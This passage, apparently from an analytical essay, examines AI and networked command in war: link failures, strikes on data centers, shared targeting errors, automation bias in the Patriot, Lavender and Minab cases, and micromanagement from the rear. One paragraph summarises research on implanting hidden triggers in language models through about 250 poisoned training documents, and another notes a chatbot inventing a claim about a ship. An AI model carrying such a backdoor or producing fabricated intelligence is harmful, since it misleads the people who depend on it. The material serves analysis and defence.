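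In July 2026, Project Convergence tested the system with a full division against an opposing force. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized". But the Army declared it ready for use in other units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

The Army's accounts of Ivy Mass and Project Convergence include no mission results. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, list goals such as a shorter time from sensor to decision and better availability of critical systems under attack, but give no figures for either. The Army could measure mission results fairly easily. Feeney writes that the emulator creates repeatable conditions. Two similar companies could therefore attempt the same attack, one with working links and one without, and then swap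 conditions. The difference in targets hit and vehicles lost would give a first real estimate of F.

### Headquarters and data centers as targets

An enemy can also attack the center itself. An American general has called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", Breaking Defense reports, and Russia has lost a series of generals to precision strikes. The US Air Force's large air operations centers would also be tempting targets. Western analysts describe a Chinese doctrine, "system destruction warfare", that targets such hubs and the connections between them. Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the US Institute of Peace, sums it up as "break the connections", whether by jamming, hacking or missiles.

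A deep bunker can protect a commander, but the commander still needs hundreds or thousands of links to aircraft, ships and ground units, and those can't all go underground. The enemy can attack the links instead of the bunker.

Centralized AI adds another kind of site to defend. In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services cloud data centers. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone landed near the third, in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes caused structural damage, power cuts and water damage from putting out fires. Banking, payment and delivery services in the region suffered outages.

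Amazon clusters its data centers so that others nearby can take over if one fails. Each region has at least three groups of them, all within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can travel between them quickly. This works well against a burst pipe or a power cut, but less well against an enemy whose drones can reach the whole cluster. An IT professor told Chan that losing several centers in one group could leave too little capacity for the work. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions.

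Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers showed that an enemy can reach such sites, but their effect on the war is unknown. The US military runs some work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence tasks, and an Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately to find out what role such centers played. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that nobody has disclosed whether the attacks affected military computing. American strikes continued at a high rate for weeks, so any disruption was probably limited or brief.

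Data centers may be easier to replace than headquarters, as long as the military has prepared for the loss. It can keep an exact copy of the data and the model on another continent, but it can't copy a staff that has worked together for a year, so an alternate headquarters has to take over with people who know less about the current battle. But there may be fewer data centers than headquarters, each serving far more units, so a badly prepared military could lose more at once.

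### When the link works but can't be trusted

In all these cases the unit at least finds out that something is wrong. An intruder may prefer to leave the link working and tamper with the messages. Cheng asks how much soldiers would trust their communications if the enemy altered every third message. They might ignore true warnings as well as false ones, so a few changes could do a lot of damage.

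After the Starlink cut-off, a Ukrainian hacker group used a simpler deception against Russian soldiers. It set up fake services on Telegram that offered to reconnect their terminals, and soldiers used them because they were desperate to get back online. The group says it collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees, and Ukraine's Defense Ministry confirmed the operation. An enemy could deliberately cut the official link and then offer a false one.

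In a September 2025 internal memo, which Reuters reported the following month, the US Army's chief technology officer rated the early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control "very high risk". The memo warned that the Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. An intruder might therefore have stayed in the system unnoticed. Because many programs share the same data, false entries could also have spread well beyond the unit where they began.

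The Army's chief information officer replied that the review had helped the service find and reduce the vulnerabilities, and the lead developer, Anduril, called the memo an outdated snapshot. That is plausible for a prototype only a few months old, but outsiders can't easily check it. At Ivy Mass, an Army team attacked the network with cyber and electronic means so that developers could fix the weaknesses it found. Bailey and Walker don't report how often the team got in or how long it took anyone to notice.

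### Weighing the remedies

Keeping data and models with the unit is the most direct answer to jamming. In the new Army system, some vehicles carry computers that keep applications running for the vehicles around them when the link to the rear fails. Ivy Sting 4 suggests that this can work for a squadron. But the local copy of the data starts to go out of date as soon as the link breaks. It will show the squadron's own tanks correctly as long as they can report to it, but it will show enemy tanks where someone last saw them. More copies also mean more machines that an enemy could capture or hack, which makes the problems in the security memo more pressing.

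Autonomous guidance can partly make up for a lost link. Russia kept using drones with autonomous guidance after it lost Starlink, though with less accuracy and speed, according to RFE/RL. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is to combine several kinds of link with more autonomous drones. That would make Ukraine less dependent on SpaceX, but it would leave some of the pilots' decisions to software.

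Having several links helps most when they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a company has three links to headquarters, each of which works 80 percent of the time. If the links fail independently, the company can reach headquarters 99.2 percent of the time. If something also disables all three links 10 percent of the time, such as a broad jamming attack or the failure of a shared supplier, that figure falls to about 89 percent.

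In the earlier model, that reliability was enough for headquarters to do better than an unaided company, but not better than a company with its own AI. The link had to work more than 71 percent of the time in the first case and more than 94 percent in the second, assuming that a company without a link keeps following its old plan. A fourth link of the same kind would hardly help, because most of the remaining failures come from the shared cause. A fiber-optic cable or a second satellite provider would help more, even if it was slower and failed more often.

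Dispersing a headquarters makes it harder to destroy but more dependent on links, because people who used to talk across a tent now have to transmit. After the cut-off, some Russian units put large antennas on the roofs of tall buildings to stay connected. The Ukrainians could see the antennas from many kilometers away and quickly targeted them. Dispersal works best if each part of the headquarters can do useful work without constantly consulting the others.

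A rehearsed fallback costs the least and covers the most causes, because a platoon can use it whether it lost its headquarters to jamming, a missile strike or a company cutting off service for legal reasons. But a PACE plan only lists four communication methods in the order soldiers should try them. It doesn't cover what they may decide once all four have failed. For that, they need to know the commander's intent and the limits of their own authority beforehand, and they need enough recent practice in deciding alone.

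They also need to know when to stop waiting. With the earlier model's invented numbers, a company does better by following its last order until the information behind it is just under ten minutes old, and then deciding for itself. That limit would differ between fronts, so a single rule for a whole army would often be wrong. The boxes from Ivy Mass could help commanders set the limit. During an exercise, commanders could cut the link without warning and record how long each company keeps obeying an order that no longer fits.

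## Whether people catch errors that everyone shares

Even when all its communications links and computers are working, a headquarters can send every unit the same wrong answer. Spare radios and backup data centers don't help, because good connections only spread the mistake sooner. Units are protected only if someone notices the error and the warning reaches the others before they act.

### The arithmetic of shared error

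Suppose 20 companies each judge whether the vehicles in front of them are tanks or decoys. Each company is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the companies' mistakes are independent. Now suppose a central system makes the judgment for all 20 instead, and is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| | 20 companies judging separately | One central system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of companies in error | 2 | 1 |
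| Chance that ten or more are in error together | About 7 in a million | 5 percent |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the number in error | 5.8 | 20 |

The central system makes half as many mistakes, but each one misleads all 20 companies. Ten or more of the separate companies would be wrong at the same time in only about one of every 140,000 decisions.

Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of companies misled. One company that shells decoys wastes a few rounds, while 20 that do so may use up the division's ammunition and reveal its guns to the enemy. If harm grows with the square of the number misled, the central system does more than three times as much damage on average. If each mistake does the same damage however many others happen, the central system is better. That could be true of many strikes on fixed targets, since hitting a second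 wrong building doesn't make the first mistake worse.

Real companies are never fully independent, because they read the same intelligence summaries and learned the same rules for telling a tank from a decoy. If a bad summary misleads all of them 1 percent of the time, the chance of ten or more errors rises from seven in a million to slightly over 1 percent. Delegation therefore protects an army from shared error only to the extent that its units have separate information. An army that gives every captain the same model and data loses much of that protection, even if the captains make all the decisions.

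Twenty units also have 20 chances to notice a mistake. If each has a 10 percent chance of seeing that the central picture is wrong, the chance that at least one sees it is about 88 percent. But the unit that notices has to be able to tell the other 19, and they have to believe it. If they do, a shared error can be easier to fix than separate ones, because one correction at the center reaches every unit.

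### Stale records, poisoned data and a single model

The simplest source of shared error is an outdated database entry. Everyone who looks it up makes the same mistake, and software that ranks targets will rank it along with the correct entries.

An enemy can also plant the error. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to give language models a hidden trigger. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much easier than making a model mistake a howitzer for a truck. An enemy may find it easier to put out better decoys than to poison the training data.

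Finally, many units may rely on one model or one platform. After Maven replaced the separate systems that Croxton describes, analysts may have had fewer occasions when two systems disagreed and somebody had to find out why. Some of those systems probably drew on the same databases, so the difference may be small.

A model's weaknesses can also make many units fail in the same conditions. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to be a good guide to its accuracy now. But fog covers a whole valley, so every unit there would get the model's least accurate advice at the same time.

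Buying a second model provides only a limited check on the first, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

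### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking, makes people worse at catching the software's mistakes. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In the example of the guns in the wood, an officer makes this error by firing because the software has labeled four logging trucks as howitzers. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as when the officer overlooks a real battery because no yellow box appeared around it.

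In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simple flight simulation with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, a much-quoted rate, even though the gauges contradicted it.

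That 65 percent is not a reliable estimate for a targeting cell, because the participants were students, no lives were at stake, and the aid was far simpler than Maven. Mosier and other colleagues found both kinds of error among professional airline pilots in a simulator, so training doesn't remove the problem. The rate in a headquarters will depend on how often the system is wrong, how busy people are, and whether they have anything to check it against.

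Relying on a good machine is also often sensible. Suppose the advice is right 95 percent of the time and a checker catches 35 percent of the bad advice, as the students did. The checker reduces the total number of errors only if he overrules good advice less than 1.8 percent of the time, or about once in 54 cases. A more suspicious checker would catch more bad advice but could easily increase the total number of errors. But if one kind of error matters more, as in the earlier example of the building that held either a command post or families, an army should accept a fair number of needless refusals to prevent one wrong strike.

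In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to see who is most likely to trust AI too much. In a simulated military task, participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the people who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as more or less competent.

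The participants were adults with no professional training in the task. Officers might do better, because they know what a plausible target looks like, or worse, because they are tired and a superior is waiting. At the Army War College, the planning team defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it. This suggests that military experience is not enough to catch such errors, though that was a single game.

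### Patriot and Aegis

The best-documented military cases are older than modern AI. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the plane's identification signal had not registered. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

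The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad because they were based on missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq might have. This is a shared error because batteries with the same settings would tend to misjudge the same kind of flight path. The inquiry also criticized the crew's training, which had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

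Patriot crews had an unusually hard task because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles they engaged by more than 4,000 to one. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have made about four such errors during the campaign. The task force found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This automation and trust made sense for the mass missile attacks the designers had in mind, but much less when most flights were friendly.

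The Tornado case doesn't clearly favor either headquarters or the front. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider air picture that other units had. The problem was that the crew relied on a single source, which in this case was local. A better link to headquarters might have saved the plane by giving them a second one.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot air-defense system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can track and shoot down aircraft and missiles with little human help. The Army mostly let Patriot run, with a crew in place to stop it if necessary. The Navy treated Aegis as something officers configure and command, and trained them to do so. The report concludes that organizations with much the same technology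 can either build automation bias into their routines or reduce it.

The comparison is plausible but covers only two systems, and ships and land batteries face different traffic. Aegis crews have also made deadly mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to O'Connor, investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computers had correctly shown the plane climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them, so a crew that trusted the computers more might not have fired.

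### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

Patriot crews had a minute because a missile might have been on its way. Israeli officers who checked targets in Gaza reportedly took even less time, under a different kind of pressure. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the check mostly confirmed that the person was a man.

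Israel's military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 428 a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could check a day's targets in about 2.4 hours. The two figures don't quite match, because the 15,000 include buildings and tunnels as well as people, and other targets may have received much more scrutiny. But the estimate suggests that longer checks were physically possible. At ten minutes per target, nine analysts could have checked a day's targets in an eight-hour shift.

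What a check covers matters as much as how long it takes. Abraham's sources said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them as militants. Confirming that a target is male would catch hardly any of these mistakes, since most of those 3,700 would presumably be men too.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal criteria. This description and the one from Abraham's sources could both be accurate if the rule required an examination but hurried officers only glanced at each target. The sources were anonymous and described their own experience, so their accounts can't establish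 how all units worked. Figures for how long the examinations took and how many targets were rejected would be better evidence than either side's description.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard navy base, which Just Security considers a lawful military target. The school building had once been part of the base.

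Satellite images showed years before the war that the school had been separated from the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the two formed one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

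American databases still listed the building as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the main target database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the entry. Reviewers who relied on the same old record were not really independent, so several reviews offered little more protection than one.

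One analyst did notice changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the main database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note. Accounts differ on what the analyst had understood. An American official quoted in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said the analyst had identified the building as a school. Torpey and The Decoder mention only changes at the site. A note clearly identifying a school should have been enough to remove the target, but someone would have had to follow up on a note about new walls.

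Some warnings did reach people. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab, the alerts were part of the platform staffs use to develop targets, and they called for someone to re-verify old entries.

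Most of the staff who might have insisted on another look had gone. Torpey reports that teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's group fell from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. People at the Pentagon already knew those lists were out of date.

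Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on February 28, a school day, and teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The local governor said the strike came at about 10:45 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It hit at least five buildings in the compound. One father had taken his son home early, leaving behind two young relatives who were waiting for their own father. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

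Airwars, a research group in London, has confirmed the names of 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Five of the adults were parents who each lost at least one child. Iranian state media have given higher figures, and outside researchers could not visit the site.

### What part AI played

All the detailed accounts trace the mistake to an outdated record that people had failed to correct. They disagree about why nobody caught it.

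*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published less than three weeks later, blames the people who compile target lists. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said a fixed site like the Minab base would have come from a list that Central Command had built up over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, and could request a computer comparison of old and new images if something seemed odd. Nobody could say whether that happened. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

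By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were giving Bloomberg a different emphasis, saying that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven, Torpey reports. Staff entered the Minab site into the system with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. If this account is right, these users made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well.

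Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is true, the problem can remain, because users can believe that software does more than its contract requires.

Cohen's account of the bypassed alerts fits automation bias much less well, because in it people overrode a computer's warning. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different tool, or if senior commanders dismissed them and the staff below never knew. But the two accounts would call for different remedies, since training people to doubt Maven would not have stopped a commander who knew the data were old and went ahead anyway.

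Claude's role is also disputed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Nobody has published evidence that Claude had anything to do with the school.

The Bloomberg account of how people used Maven probably deserves more weight than the early one, because its sources took part in the review. But they were anonymous, and some may have preferred to blame a contractor's product rather than their commanders. The retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, but a human decision protects civilians only if the person making it has a real chance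 of learning that the target is a school.

### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reports. The first two stages of the usual damage assessment had taken less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. The officer leading the separate investigation submitted a report to Central Command in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the November 3 elections. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

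Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest to an official admission by testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, and later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have played a part.

Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the military was obliged to take all feasible precautions and had clearly failed to do so. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The findings on AI still depend on unnamed officials and could change if the Pentagon publishes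 its report.

### Shared errors without AI

Armies made this kind of mistake long before they could attribute it to software. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not show the embassy's current location, although the embassy had moved in 1996. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the building before the attack, but it went ahead. Most of what happened in Minab follows the same pattern, with a school in place of the embassy.

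Supporters of AI can fairly cite this history, in which people shared errors through old maps and databases and were often too busy or too confident to check. A machine can compare a thousand target records with recent images and public maps without getting tired. Albergotti likens the debate to the one about self-driving cars, whose accidents get far more attention than those of human drivers even when the cars are safer overall.

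The comparison with cars leaves out the number of journeys. A safer car doesn't usually make people drive ten times as far, but Maven reportedly allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day of the Iran war. Suppose a slower staff attacks 100 targets and gets 2 percent of them wrong, while a faster one attacks 1,000 and gets 1 percent wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from two to ten. Albergotti also warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

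AI can also introduce errors that an old map would not. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot generated a made-up claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

### What could catch the next one

The most promising remedy is a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date. A reviewer who consults the same database will probably miss all 20. A reviewer who uses fresh images or public maps and catches 80 percent of the errors will leave four, and another independent check that catches 80 percent of those will leave about one.

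Such checks also produce false alarms. If the first one wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 good targets, the staff will have 65 alerts to examine, of which only 16 are real. People who see three false alarms for every true one start to ignore the alerts, which may partly explain why commanders bypassed them before Minab. An enemy could cause more false alarms by marking a barracks as a school on a public map. Still, examining 65 targets is much less work than checking 1,000.

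Central Command has moved some way in this direction by adding more public information to its targeting process and tightening its rules for refreshing planned targets. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that this has already caught some anomalies.

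But Maven still can't correct the main database, so anyone who uses the record outside Maven will see the old entry until a person corrects it. The new checks may also miss a wrong record that doesn't contradict anything else in the system. If users expected Maven to catch stale records before it did, they may now expect it to catch all of them.

Reviewing fixed targets for longer takes less staff time than it might seem. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. The ten people who used to work on civilian harm at Central Command could have done that in about two working days, and the one who remained would have needed about a month. They had other duties, and ten minutes may be too little for a difficult site, but the Minab building had been on a list for years before the review became urgent. There is much less time to review a missile launcher that will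 drive away in fifteen minutes.

Training helps most if it exposes people to wrong advice. An exercise could include targets that the instructors have deliberately mislabeled, as the Patriot crews' training should have included false alarms. The share of these errors that officers catch would be more relevant to a headquarters than the students' numbers. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest some caution about brief courses, because people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much. People who check machines all day may also lose the ability to judge without them.

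Showing uncertainty on the screen is useful if it is the right kind. A vision model could be 99 percent sure that it was looking at a building in Minab and have no information about who was inside. A commander would have learned more from the date when a person last verified the record. But if Cohen's sources are right, the commanders had seen such warnings, so showing the date would not have been enough. The system would need to block a stale target until someone rechecks it or signs a statement accepting the risk. That would sometimes delay a justified strike, but it would also make it easy to find out afterward who decided to go ahead.

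Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, thinks the most important check comes after the attack. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies the way militaries already work. An army that doesn't assess the results of its attacks can't know whether its tools are helping.

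Cohen reports that after Minab, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it. The broader intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike had not begun by early July. One American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Staffs went on choosing targets for months, though most of them could not read about what had gone wrong with the first list.

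## Whether seniors take over and juniors stop deciding

An army can keep mission command in its manuals while its officers stop practicing it. Superiors who can see the front may start to direct the fighting there, and subordinates who expect this may stop deciding for themselves. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, admitted that in practice "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do" and warned that an army that fights this way will lose. Few headquarters used AI in 2017, so the habit must have older causes.

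### From the telegraph to the helicopter

The telegraph first let distant superiors interfere from day to day. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes how generals in England used it during the Crimean War of 1853–56 to send daily plans to the front. Moltke thought the unluckiest supreme commander was one who had to account for his plans every hour, whether to an official at his headquarters or through "a telegraph wire attached to his back". *An audacious decision can be arrived at by one man only* (2016), a blog post that quotes him in translation, also gives his view that superiors who keep intervening gain less than they think, because they do other people's work, belittle those people's ability and end up with more duties than they can fulfill. He also thought that when superiors give many orders, the important one gets lost.

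But Moltke himself used the telegraph in 1866 to coordinate the opening moves against Austria from his office in Berlin, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. This was consistent with his warnings, because bringing several armies together was the central command's job, and his complaint about the telegraph was that political authorities used it to supervise the commander in chief. People still chose whether to use the telegraph to interfere.

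Radio tempted senior leaders to direct much smaller units. Singer writes that Hitler sent highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front. In 1975, when American forces tried to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he eventually switched off his radios.

In Vietnam, a battalion commander in the middle of a fight might have the brigade, division and corps commanders circling overhead in helicopters, all giving advice or orders, according to StrategyPage's *The Micromanagement Monster Returns* (2012). The article gives no count of how often this happened, so it may describe the worst days rather than typical ones.

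The helicopters were also useful. The 1st Cavalry Division had flying command posts with special radio equipment, from which a commander could watch the battle area, talk to all the supporting units and move troops, according to Weapons and Warfare. One commander overhead could help companies that couldn't see each other through the trees, but three commanders giving separate orders would mostly confuse them. The remedy was setting a rule about who was in charge rather than using fewer helicopters.

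### Command by screen in Lebanon

In the summer of 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah in southern Lebanon, in what the reporter Barbara Opall-Rome called its first digitized ground war. Investigators later found "egregious cases" of commanders who relied on sensor feeds instead of going forward to judge critical points, according to *Tech Terrible for Israeli Ops?* (2006), which quotes her report. "Plasma", after the screens in headquarters, became a term of derision. The commander of the 162nd Division commanded from inside Israel throughout the war and crossed the border only twice, briefly. Two of his brigades were involved in one of the war's biggest blunders, which killed 12 Israeli soldiers. Opall-Rome left open whether his distance caused it or he was unlucky.

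This differs from the failing in Vietnam, where critics accused the division commander of having too little contact with his troops, not of giving too many orders. A screen can encourage both mistakes because it makes distant commanders feel informed enough to stay where they are.

In *The IDF in the Years before the Second Lebanon War*, Kaplinsky (2017), who was the army's deputy chief of staff during the war, blames habits the army had formed earlier. From 2000 it had mainly fought Palestinian armed groups through small raids in the West Bank and Gaza. It could usually wait a day or two to arrest a suspect, so it postponed raids when bad weather hampered its surveillance. It also kept brigade commanders in the rear, which Kaplinsky still considers right for that kind of fighting. Officers argued about this after gunmen in Hebron killed Colonel Dror Weinberg, a brigade commander who had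 gone out to look for them.

In Lebanon some commanders kept the same habits. They stayed close to their screens, and Kaplinsky implies that some postponed attacks because of the weather, even in a war. They were also badly prepared. The army had halved its training budget between 2001 and 2006 and spent nothing on training reservists in 2003. Some officers had never led a full company before Lebanon.

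Kaplinsky shared responsibility for these choices, which makes his admissions more credible but gives him a reason to stress the government's budget cuts. Udi Shani, a reserve general who conducted an internal investigation, put more of the blame on the army's leadership. He said the army's chief, Dan Halutz, should have spent more time near the front and listened more to dissent, according to Gulf News' *'Erroneous' tactics defeated Israeli army in Lebanon*. Neither explanation treats the screens as the main cause. They made it easier to command from the rear, but the army had already taught its officers to do so.

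### "Tactical generals" in Iraq and Afghanistan

Drones gave American generals live video of individual soldiers, and Singer interviewed officers about the effects. One four-star general proudly described watching a compound for two hours, ordering the strike and choosing the size of the bomb. A battalion commander in Iraq had four generals telling him where to put his units during a battle. A special operations captain was hunting an escaped insurgent when a brigadier general, four levels above him, radioed to tell him where to put individual soldiers.

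Singer calls such officers "tactical generals". The name reverses the "strategic corporal", Marine General Charles Krulak's term for a junior soldier whose actions can affect a whole war.

Several superiors can also give a unit conflicting orders. In Afghanistan, one senior commander ordered a Marine officer to seize a town 50 miles away, a second ordered him to seize only the road outside it, and a third ordered him only to patrol within five miles of his base. He took the town. He was a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War and felt confident enough to risk his career, but a less experienced officer might not have.

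Live pictures can also mislead the people watching them. During Operation Anaconda, some commanders saw live images of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. A year later, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, saw no enemy symbols near several Army units on his digital map and angrily concluded that the units were idle. The units were fighting one of the toughest battles of the invasion, against groups of irregulars too small to have their own symbols.

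Even a general who understands the scene perfectly has to neglect something else to direct it. Singer points out that a captain who loses a decision to a general can't take over the general's strategic work in return.

His evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews. He doesn't say how many officers reported no interference, so we can't tell how common interference was. But the stories come from different services and both wars, and Milley, as Army chief of staff, later described the same habit.

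In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) compare two cases that help separate the effects of technology from those of culture. During the advance on Baghdad in 2003, the whole chain of command could follow the 1st Marine Division on the network and could have controlled it in detail, but its superiors chose to let its commander make his own decisions. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the theater commander often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

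Colonel Mark Boone, writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), attributes much of the change to the kind of war being fought. In a counterinsurgency, one strike that kills civilians can do great political damage, so the military moved approval upward until colonels were making captains' decisions, which better video made practical. Boone also blames a generation of officers who had grown used to constant drone coverage and perfect communications.

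Company bosses may have followed the same pattern. According to Nextgov (2017), a Harvard Business School study found that American chief executives became more directly involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006, as personal computers spread. The timing alone is weak evidence that computers caused the change, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that plant managers had less autonomy in firms with intranets.

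### When the view from above helps

A superior who looks past the chain of command can also learn things that subordinates don't report. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) takes its title from van Creveld's term for sending trusted officers to look at one part of an army. Napoleon told an aide, Lebrun, to visit one of his corps and report on its infantry, artillery and hospitals, and the rumors going around. At Blenheim in 1704, the Duke of Marlborough used aides to carry orders to his flanks and report on the battle, so that he could stay at the critical point of his line.

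These commanders were successful, so their examples don't show how often the method works. An aide on horseback was also too slow to help Napoleon position individual soldiers, whereas a drone shows a general what its operator sees, live. Simonetti and Tripodi note a warning in Marine Corps doctrine that directed telescopes can damage the trust between a commander and subordinates.

Singer accepts that intervention can be right. Nobody knows the commander's intent better than the commander, and subordinates have lost battles by misreading it. The four-star general's two hours of watching also compare well with the 20-second checks that officers described in Gaza. He had time to see armed men going in and out, and the authority to wait.

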